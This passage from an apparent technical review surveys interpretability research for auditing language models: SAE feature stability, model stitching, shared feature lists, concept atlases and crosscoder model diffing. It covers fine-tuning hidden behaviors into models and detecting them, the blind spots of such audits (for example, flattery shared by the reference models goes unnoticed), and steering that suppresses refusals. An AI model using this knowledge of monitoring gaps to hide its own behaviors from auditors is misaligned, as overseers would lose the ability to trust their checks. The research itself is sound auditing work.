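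Comparisons between language models are more relevant to a reader model and its subject, since both usually process text. The results vary a great deal with the test. Koepke and colleagues had six language models read captions of images from the same category, and RSA scores for the order within a category were between 0.94 and 0.98. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models on sentences from the web and found an overall score of about 0.53. The score dropped to about 0.10 when they counted only neighbors within the nearest 0.5% of sentences.

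The 16 models included old ones such as GPT-2, which may account for some of the gap between the studies. Distances among near neighbors are also similar, so small errors can easily change their order. Still, the drop is large enough to worry about. The describing model and the model it describes might both represent two answers as apologies, but represent the differences between those apologies quite differently.

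Some pairs of models barely align. Before building their common space, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama 3.2 3B, then used it to find the matching text among 4,096 texts. For every candidate, the match was correct either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time.

Even close similarity between models does not guarantee similar abilities. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares three families of models, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, trained on the same text but with different ways of accessing earlier parts of it. The families became more similar as the models got larger. At about 2.8 billion parameters, though, Pythia retrieved facts from early in a long input 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV never. Across 74 pairs of models, the more similar pairs tended to have larger gaps in ability (rank correlation 0.48, or 0.30 after controlling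 for size). A model can therefore resemble the one it describes by these measures and still be unable to do what that model does.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used 800 reasoning problems to test where in the network language models are similar. They split each model's layers at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If the result is general, a reader resembles the subject more in how it processes the input than in how it chooses what to write.

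The CKA score of 0.875 is poor evidence of learned concepts, because untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. The comparison also used only a few hundred problems and activations with thousands of numbers, conditions in which Gröger and colleagues predict high scores by chance. The fall in scores from early to late layers is harder to dismiss, since those scores come from the same models on the same problems.

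### Matching features between models

Two studies from 2024 compared models through their SAE features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer like most language models, with a Mamba model of similar size, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and found each Pythia feature's best match in any layer of Mamba.

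The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead of SAE features, they found almost no similarity.

Most of the apparent difference between the two architectures seems to come from the SAEs. Comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia gave an average of 0.81. Comparing Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and here also the order of its training data, gave 0.76. So of the 0.26 by which Pythia and Mamba fall short of a perfect match, about 0.19 appears when only the SAEs change. A different training run adds 0.05, and a different architecture adds 0.02, though these effects may not add up this way in general.

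The features that matched closely were mostly simple ones, such as those for one word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns usually matched at 0.3 to 0.8, often because the two features in a pair were active on the same theme but strongest on different examples. Features for flattery or unsafe advice are presumably among the complex ones, so the average probably overstates how well they match.

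Lan and colleagues combined both kinds of measure. They paired features by correlation, then tested whether the paired features' directions formed similar arrangements in the two models. Before scoring, they discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

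For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the feature pairs left after filtering scored 0.70 on SVCCA, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, but only 0.195 on RSA. Features for particular subjects could match more closely. In two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. These scores are good evidence that models have some well-matched regions, but they provide little evidence about a reader's gaps, because the filters removed the features without a good partner.

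### The same model with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) directly examined a problem that Wang and colleagues' baseline had pointed to. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, varying only the random starting weights.

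An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs one SAE's features one to one with another's, making the average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features qualified, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

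Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight, and this share seemed to be leveling off above zero as more SAEs were added. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger SAEs and more active features per token reduced it.

Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia had no feature for those citations.

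The size of the SAE also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A feature carried new information if it improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and duplicated information already there if it made the reconstruction worse.

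Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them stood for the phrase "make sure", which GPT-2 represented but the smallest SAE had no feature for. On text where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.589 from its usual level, about twice the rise in the second-smallest.

Larger vocabularies have a different drawback. They can merge several concepts into one feature, because training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. To describe a blue square, a small SAE might use one feature for blue and one for square, while a large one can learn a single feature for "blue square". Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital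 E, among others. The second SAE recovered only 55% of the variation in those directions, so many features do not split this cleanly. But a concept that seems to be missing from a large SAE may be spread over several compounds.

In the largest study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but they used a different model and an SAE twice the size. The rate also varied widely between features. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% had one in 5% or fewer.

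The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They mostly responded to spelling, capitals or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of features were still unstable.

Individual features rarely reappeared from run to run, but together these features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, as in the rotated example. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but split it into different features each time, and a given feature reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The experiment does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

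Unstable features may still matter, because a feature for a rare but important behavior would have a small average effect too.

### When a feature is missing

Jiang and colleagues used a single SAE for Llama, and another training run might have produced a noticeably different list of features. If the list has no feature for unsafe advice, this gap in the reader's vocabulary may mean that Llama lacks the concept, or only that the SAE did not give it a feature of its own.

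Training more SAEs can distinguish these possibilities for some features but not others. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of runs, $n$ independent runs will all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.75$, three runs would all lack it less than 2% of the time. With $p = 0.05$, ten runs would all lack it about 60% of the time, even though the model represents the concept.

For these unstable features, a better test is to skip the SAE and train a simple classifier on the reader's activations, using labeled examples of safe and unsafe advice. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the distinction and the problem is in the vocabulary. Another option is a more stable type of SAE. An older design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested had almost no unstable features, but it explained less of the variance (0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.89 for their main design). They also pooled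 features from several runs and built a new SAE from the most stable ones, which explained almost as much variance.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. When a feature of one model has no match in another, the proper baseline is how often that feature has a match in a second SAE trained on the first model. Training one shared list of features on several models at once partly avoids this problem. In Ognev and colleagues' shared list, features correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as features from separate SAEs matched after training, although the shared training itself favors such correlation.

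It is also unclear whether larger models have features that smaller ones lack, which is the most important question when an older model describes a stronger one. Wang and colleagues raise the question, but their two models were almost the same size. Lan and colleagues compared a 2-billion-parameter model with a 9-billion-parameter one, but kept only the features that matched. Leask and colleagues found new features in larger SAEs, but all the SAEs were trained on the same model. A fair test would train several SAEs of equal size on both a small and a large model, and count a feature as new only if it appears reliably in the large model's SAEs and never in the small model's.

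## Transfer experiments: reusing one model's features and labels for another

Labelling an SAE means writing and checking tens of thousands of short descriptions, and researchers usually start again for each new model. Several groups have tried to save this work by reusing features and labels from a model they have already studied. Researchers can also compare the reused features with an SAE trained directly on the new model, which helps show what the reused features miss.

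### Model stitching

A simple way to transfer features between models is model stitching, which fits a map from one model's activations to another's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, using pairs from Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They ran the same web text through both models and trained one map from the smaller to the larger, $T_\uparrow$, and one from the larger to the smaller, $T_\downarrow$, with a penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other.

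These maps let researchers use the small model's SAE on the large model. The downward map converts the large model's activation $h_B$ into the small model's space, the SAE rewrites it as a few features, and the upward map converts the result back:

$$\hat{h}_B = T_\uparrow\big(\text{SAE}_A(T_\downarrow(h_B))\big)$$

Because both maps are affine, the three steps amount to a single new SAE for the large model, whose features can keep their old labels.

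The transferred SAE is much worse than the original. The Gemma 2 2B SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42% after the move to Gemma 2 9B. For the Pythia pair, unexplained variance rose from 17% to 52%. Part of the loss is unavoidable because activations have 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, so the downward map discards at least 1,280 dimensions before the SAE is applied. Chen and colleagues mainly recommend the transferred SAE as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, this further training reached high levels of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

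They also tested single directions by steering Gemma to answer in other languages. For each language, they subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on that language's tokens, then added the resulting direction while Gemma answered 163 prompts that did not ask for a particular language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for five languages.

| Language | 2B, its own direction | 9B, its own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
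|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |

Both models have directions that produce Greek and Czech, so the failure to transfer these concepts comes from the map between the models. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, probably because the map was trained on mostly English pages, where large errors on Greek were barely penalized. A borrowed direction sometimes works better than a model's own. For French, the larger model's own direction produced 9% French answers, while the borrowed one produced 69%.

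To see which SAE features transfer, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently. Many semantic features transferred very well, but many others hardly transferred at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a small reader's features will capture a larger subject model's grammar but miss some of its finer distinctions in meaning.

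All of these pairs came from one model family and shared a tokenizer. The researchers also left special tokens out of the maps' training, including the markers that separate turns in a chat. Directions for following format instructions transferred less well, and the researchers suspect the missing markers were the reason.

### One list of features for four models

Stitching uses features that one model learned without reference to the other. Ognev and colleagues instead trained a single SAE, called SharedSAE, on four models at once. The models were Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, all base models, meaning they had no chat training.

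The first step is to line up the text in matching windows, as with crosscoders, and take each model's activation at the last token of its window. In 93% of cases, a window needed only one token from each model. Alignment failed partway through nine of about 11,500 passages, seven at phrases in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao and two at long strings of digits.

Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation into strengths $a_m$ for the same 32,768 features. The next step is to choose which features count as active. The method scales each model's list of strengths to length 1, adds the four lists, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals:

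$$I = \operatorname{Top}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

The scaling matters because some models' activations are about a thousand times larger than others'. In an invented example, there are two models, three features and room for only one feature. Model A has strengths (8, 6, 0) and model B has (0, 60, 80). Without scaling, model B's larger numbers decide the totals and feature 3 wins. After scaling, the strengths are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the totals are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and feature 2 wins, although it is neither model's strongest. Choosing jointly therefore favors features the models share over those that are strongest in only one of them.

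Each model's decoder then learns to rebuild that model's activation from the chosen features, using the feature strengths from its own model and from the others. In half of the training steps, the features are chosen using only one randomly selected model, so that the list can later be used with only one model running. To add a new model, the researchers freeze the list and train only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for that model.

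When features were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 0.803 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for SAEs trained separately on each model. The median correlation of a feature's strengths between models was 0.785 for SharedSAE and 0.43 for features from separate SAEs that were matched after training. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds had a median correlation of 0.77, so part of the disagreement between separate SAEs comes from the SAEs themselves rather than the models.

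Attaching models later worked about as well. Ognev and colleagues held out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards. The attached model kept about 98% of the variance that its own SAE explained. The figure was 97% for a newer Qwen model with a different architecture and slightly above 100% for a chat-trained version of Llama.

The evidence on labels is much thinner. The researchers sampled 100 features, had a language model write one label for each, and scored how clearly each label identified its feature in each of the four models. They kept only the label-model pairs that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which excluded 89.4% of them. The same rule excluded between 90% and 96% of pairs for the separate SAEs, so sharing does not explain the high exclusion rate. Only about 17 of the 100 features had a label that was clear in at least one model. Those labels transferred well,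 with an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models.

Another test gave a far better result. For each of 90 features, the researchers wrote a separate label from each of the four models' strongest examples, then compared the labels. All four named the same concept in 88 cases. But most of these features came from a group selected for wide use and high correlation across models, so the test is weak evidence about the average feature.

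Features with the same label can also have different effects in different models. Ognev and colleagues steered each model along the same feature and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose most. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0 for unrelated features. The true overlap is probably higher, because the same feature promoted English words for rock layers in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Ognev and colleagues still describe the effect as partly model-specific in their appendices. Features for single words, such as names of months, never steered any model toward producing those words.

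The researchers also searched for 13 kinds of concept that earlier interpretability work had reported. They accepted a feature only if it responded to the concept in all four models and its strongest examples in ordinary text matched that meaning. Most candidates failed, often because the feature responded to a related topic instead. Six features passed, including ones for positive appraisal and hedged statements.

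About 3% of the measured features had correlations near zero between models. These features were rare, with a median of 76 appearances in 300,000 tokens, compared with 1,359 for features that correlated above 0.5. Some rare features still matched. Although they appeared only 20 to 99 times in 100,000 tokens, their strongest examples were at exactly the same places in all four models. These features mostly detected single words, such as "free" or "United".

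### Adapters and atlases

Kim and colleagues connect models through a common space instead of a common list of features. Each model has its own linear encoder and decoder, called an adapter pair, and all the models share two small networks. They trained the space on four models, then added other models by fitting only a new adapter pair for each. Adding a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model took about 10,000 matched pieces of text, and more text brought almost no improvement.

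One SAE trained on the common space then works for every model. It has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number found in either. For the same text, two models' active features had an overlap of about 0.6, or roughly 24 of the 32. For each of 590 candidate features, they also compared the inputs that activated it most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.569. If the sets were of equal size, about 73% of one model's top inputs for a typical feature were also top inputs in the other.

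These figures cover only models that passed the screening test. Five of the nine candidates failed it, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. Other methods have connected a smaller Gemma 3 model and a 7B Mistral model, so the failures may come more from the simple linear test than from any deep difference between the models.

Activations from wide models also lose a lot of their variance in a common space of 3,072 dimensions. After encoding and decoding, Qwen3 14B's activations kept 0.591 of their variance, while those of Falcon3 10B, which fit the space, kept 0.965. But a search in the common space still found the matching text at least 99.9% of the time for every one of these added models, including Qwen3 14B, because finding the right text requires far less information than reproducing the activation.

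A concept atlas is a labelled set of features that researchers prepare once and use to interpret new models. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B as their atlas. They ran 500,000 pieces of text through Gemma and the new model, kept only each unit's highest activation in each piece, and fitted a map between the two models, restricted to rotations and reflections. A researcher can choose an atlas feature, such as one labelled as chess terminology, and rank the new model's units by their similarity to it. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the top units for this feature responded to commentary on chess games and to news about a chess program.

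Such a ranking always has a top result, even if the new model doesn't represent the concept, so someone has to read the examples to check. A search that starts from Gemma's labels also cannot find a concept that has no label in Gemma's atlas. The map loses detail too. When Ognev and colleagues attached two models to their own list with a similar linear map, the models kept 67% and 69% of the variance that their own SAEs explained, compared with 97% and 98% with newly trained encoders and decoders.

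Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained an atlas of 65,536 features on four chat models instead of one, then attached a fifth by fitting only a decoder. All five models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each text, the four reference models determine which features are active. The decoder then predicts the fifth model's activation from those features, and its weights show how strongly that model uses each one.

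A given text therefore activates the same features whichever model the researchers attach. These features describe how the reference models represent the text, which is uncomfortably close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about. Information specific to the new model has to come from the decoder's weights or from what the decoder fails to predict.

The decoder left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen. When Qwen was one of the four reference models, its figure was 53%, so leaving it out of the atlas accounts for some of the 73%, but much of the unexplained variance would remain even with Qwen included.

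*Less is Enough* (2026) reports a more practical kind of transfer. The researchers used an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B to find features missing from a training set, then had Llama write new examples to fill the gaps. Fine-tuning on these examples improved Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B as well as Llama. When the researchers varied which model supplied the features, which wrote the examples and which learned from them, Llama's features gave the best guidance.

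The result suggests that a gap in the training data found with one model's features is often a real gap for other models. It is weaker evidence that the other models have matching features, because more varied training data could help them even if they don't. The method also finds only features that are missing from the data but that Llama already represents, so it cannot reveal a concept that Llama lacks.

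### From explained variance to described behavior

SharedSAE explains about 97% as much variance as separate SAEs do, but that figure has little to do with how much it can describe compared with them.

Variance explained is an average over all tokens. Suppose that a behavior appears on one token in 10,000, and that it accounts for a fifth of the variance there. If those tokens are otherwise typical, the behavior's share of the total variance is

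$$0.0001 \times 0.2 = 0.00002$$

Removing the behavior entirely would lower a score of 0.80300 to 0.80298. The 0.028 difference between SharedSAE and the separate SAEs could come from 1,400 missing behaviors of this size. Training has the same bias, because getting common patterns right reduces the error of an SAE or a map the most. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their averages give little weight to rare tokens.

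Even among the active features, those shared by all the models account for most of the explained variance. On an average token, the four models in SharedSAE had 59 of their 128 active features in common. Those 59 explained 0.725 of the variance, compared with 0.803 for all 128. The other 69, more than half of each model's active features, therefore contributed less than a tenth of the explained variance, and anything specific to one model would be among them.

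Researchers also check reconstructions by putting them back into the model and measuring how well it still predicts the next token. On a scale where 1 is the untouched model and 0 is a model with its activations replaced by their average, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963. This measure is closer to behavior, but it is still an average over educational web pages. The chat-trained Llama's excellent variance score comes from the same kind of text. A chat model processing web pages has few occasions to refuse a request, flatter a user or ask for clarification, so the score hardly tests whether features learned from base models can describe what chat training added.

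Kim and colleagues came closer to testing behaviors directly. They trained classifiers on the common space for nine traits, including refusal, sycophancy and bias, and applied them unchanged to OLMo, which had contributed no training examples. The average score was 0.966 on the models that had supplied the training examples and 0.959 on OLMo. A score of 1 means that the classifier ranks every positive example above every negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

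However, the classifiers mostly learned to recognize types of text. The "refusal" examples are harmful and harmless requests, so a high score shows that a model's activations distinguish the two kinds of request, but not whether the model refused them. The "sycophancy" examples contrast two kinds of prompt from a test of flattery. Every classifier scored a perfect 1.000 on them, which suggests that the classifiers could tell the prompts apart by their wording. Scores dropped most on bias, from at least 0.956 on the training models to 0.853 on OLMo. That task depends on a subtler distinction, whether a question supplies enough information to answer it.

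In another experiment, Kim and colleagues converted one model's activation at the last token and inserted it halfway through a second model, which then predicted the next token. When they inserted a Llama activation into Qwen, the prediction matched Qwen's own 86.6% of the time and Llama's 67.8%, barely above the 67.2% rate at which the two models agreed without any transfer. The activation therefore carried over almost nothing specific to Llama's predictions. When the text included a question about which AI model was speaking, the combined system named Qwen. The design favors this outcome, because Qwen kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens, and Llama's next token may not have been determined by its middle layer. Still, the experiment shows that activations can transfer well enough to predict text fluently without carrying the traits that distinguish the models.

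Some familiar behaviors, such as refusal, do transfer. Wu and Che found atlas features that differed between refusing and complying with harmful requests, then steered the attached models along the corresponding directions. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. The reference models were all chat models, so it is unsurprising that their shared features include refusal.

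Wu and Che then planted behaviors that the reference models lacked. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, or bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each copy, they subtracted the atlas's reconstruction from the activations and trained a small SAE on the remainder. They ranked the SAE's features by how much more active each was on answers showing the planted behavior than on control answers. In every run, the top feature matched the planted behavior. Steering against the top six features eliminated the behavior, although they warn that this can make answers generic.

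In an ordinary SAE trained on Mistral's full activations, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average. That comparison probably favors the new method, because its small SAE was trained on 360 answers collected for the test, while the ordinary one was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers also knew what behavior they had planted and had prompts that brought it out every time. The experiment shows that a distinctive behavior can be in the part of an activation that the borrowed features fail to reconstruct, where anyone reading only the borrowed labels would miss it, though it doesn't rule out that the atlas's own features contained some trace of the behavior.

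The same method also found something nobody had planted. On political topics, the remainder for Qwen contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Steering against them reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on the prompts tested, and left answers to 100 unrelated prompts essentially unchanged. The atlas had features for political subjects such as protests and surveillance, but it did not capture this way of writing about them. Because the features came from the remainder, they had no labels, and someone had to interpret them from scratch. An automated rubric scored the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

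Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has about 15 billion. None of the experiments attaches a model as far ahead of the reference models as GPT-5 is ahead of Llama 3.3. Interpreting the remainder also depends on which models went into the atlas. Wu and Che point out that a mechanism common to all the reference models will look normal. If all four flatter their users, a new model's flattery will not stand out in the remainder, and researchers will find it only if one of the atlas's features is labeled as flattery.

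## Searches for features that only one of two models has

A shared list of features mostly describes what its models have in common and tends to leave out features that only one of them has. Several groups have searched for those features directly. They call this model diffing, after the tools programmers use to compare two versions of a file. If it works, researchers could list features a reader model might lack without first having to think of a behavior to test.

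### How a crosscoder sorts features

The main tool is the crosscoder, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced. As Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, it computes a single list of feature strengths $f$ from both models' activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and rebuilds each activation from that model's own feature directions, $d_i^A$ or $d_i^B$. Training minimizes

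$$L = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features in proportion to the length of their directions. If a feature helps to rebuild only model A's activations, training can lower the penalty by shrinking $d_i^B$ to zero. The relative length of the two directions then shows which model the feature belongs to:

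$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 1 means only A has it, and a value near 0 means only B has it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive ones.

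*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared Claude-like models and found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to contexts with no obvious connection. The paper attributes this to competition for space in the list of features. Suppose that a feature removes 5 units of error from each model it helps to rebuild, and adds 2 units of penalty for each. A shared feature then gains $2 \times (5 - 2) = 6$ and an exclusive one gains 3, so if there is room for only one more feature, the shared one is added. An exclusive feature gets a place only if it is useful more often, for example because it combines several unrelated patterns.

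They reproduced the effect with artificial data. When the crosscoder had 4,096 features available for 450 true ones, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 1,024 features for 700 true ones, the exclusive features were active more often. Real models are probably closer to this second, more crowded case, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs are far from listing everything a model represents. A crosscoder can therefore leave out a real difference between two models because a shared feature lowered its training loss more.

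### Differences that are not there

The penalty can also cause the opposite mistake, making a feature look exclusive to one model when both models represent the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this can happen in comparisons of a base model with its chat-trained version.

In complete shrinkage, the base model represents a concept more weakly than the chat model does. The penalty pushes the base model's direction to zero, even though a short direction would have improved the reconstruction.

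In latent decoupling, other features reconstruct a chat-only feature's concept in the base model. In the simplest case, a shared concept is split into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text. If each has strength 3 and a direction of length 1, together they add $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 6$ to the penalty. A single shared feature with the same strength and directions of length 1 would add $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. The penalty is therefore the same with or without the split, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features with identical directions.

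One test for these errors scales a chat-only feature by the factor $\beta$ that best fits each model's activations. The ratio $\beta_{\text{base}} / \beta_{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models represent it equally. Computing the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for the reconstruction error shows which of the two errors occurred. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

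The errors largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. The remaining chat-only features were interpretable. One represented users stating something false, and several represented different reasons to refuse.

Even this better list was incomplete. Minder and colleagues added the listed features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how close the predictions came to the real chat model's. The features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Much of what chat training changed was therefore missing from the crosscoder's vocabulary. The method also cannot distinguish a concept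 that chat training created from an old one that became active in new situations.

### Reserving features for each model

These studies compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different companies, using BatchTopK and a new design called the dedicated feature crosscoder. It divides the list into three parts before training starts: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. Each model's activations can use only its own part and the shared part:

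$$L = \Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives features that have stopped being active. A feature in $I_A$ cannot reduce the loss by helping to rebuild model B, so training does not push it to become a shared feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. They passed the second model's directions through a random affine map to imitate the internal arrangement of another architecture. They counted a concept as found if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

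The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, especially when the list had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually produced more false positives too, either shared concepts in the wrong part of the list or features that matched nothing. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features. The researchers argue that in a safety audit, finding more of the exclusive concepts justifies the extra false positives.

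The task was simpler with artificial data than it is in practice, because each concept was either present in a model as a single direction or absent. Real models may represent the same concept in different ways.

In real models, nobody knows in advance which features are exclusive to one model, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They use a separately trained stitching map to translate a feature's direction from one model into the other. They then steer both models along that feature and ask them open questions such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. For example, steering along one feature made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user". Claude rated the similarity 1, so the feature scored 5.

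In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the dedicated features received a score of 5 on this measure more often than the features from a standard crosscoder that were most skewed toward one model. Many of these skewed features scored 1.

A score of 5 shows only that the feature lost its effect when mapped to the other model, not that the other model lacks the feature. In the stitching experiments, Greek would have looked exclusive to the smaller Gemma model by this test, even though the larger one had its own working Greek direction.

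### What turned up in real models

Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, and in the main runs the researchers reserved 5% of them for each model. Among the features reserved for Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about June 4, 1989. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen defended the government's actions as intended to maintain stability. When they suppressed it, Qwen described the protests, the use of force and the civilian casualties.

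Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. When strongly steered along this feature, Llama answered a request to describe Italy by praising the United States. Both features scored 5 for exclusivity. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had a CCP alignment feature, but that model is built on a Qwen3 model, so this finding is not an independent replication.

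Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics that it would normally decline to reproduce, though it invented most of them and became much less coherent. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they had not known about this difference beforehand, so it is their best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

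GPT-OSS-20B also had what the researchers call a ChatGPT identity feature. Their automatic labelling had described it as a general "OpenAI" feature, for text presenting OpenAI as a research organization or company. Steering along it made the model state that it was ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only once its answers had become incoherent. In several of the published examples, the model repeatedly attributes the words "You are ChatGPT" to the user, so the feature might represent a familiar opening instruction as much as an identity.

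The label for Qwen's CCP alignment feature is more misleading. It refers to terms related to human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists, which fairly describes the text that activates the feature. But the label doesn't mention that strengthening the feature makes Qwen defend the Chinese government, so someone searching the labels for pro-government bias could easily miss the feature.

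To see how reliably the features appear, the researchers trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of their features for each model and used different random seeds, and the other two reserved 3% and 1%. The researchers also trained one standard crosscoder.

| Feature | Dedicated crosscoders (of 5) | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 5 | found |
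| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 4 | not found |
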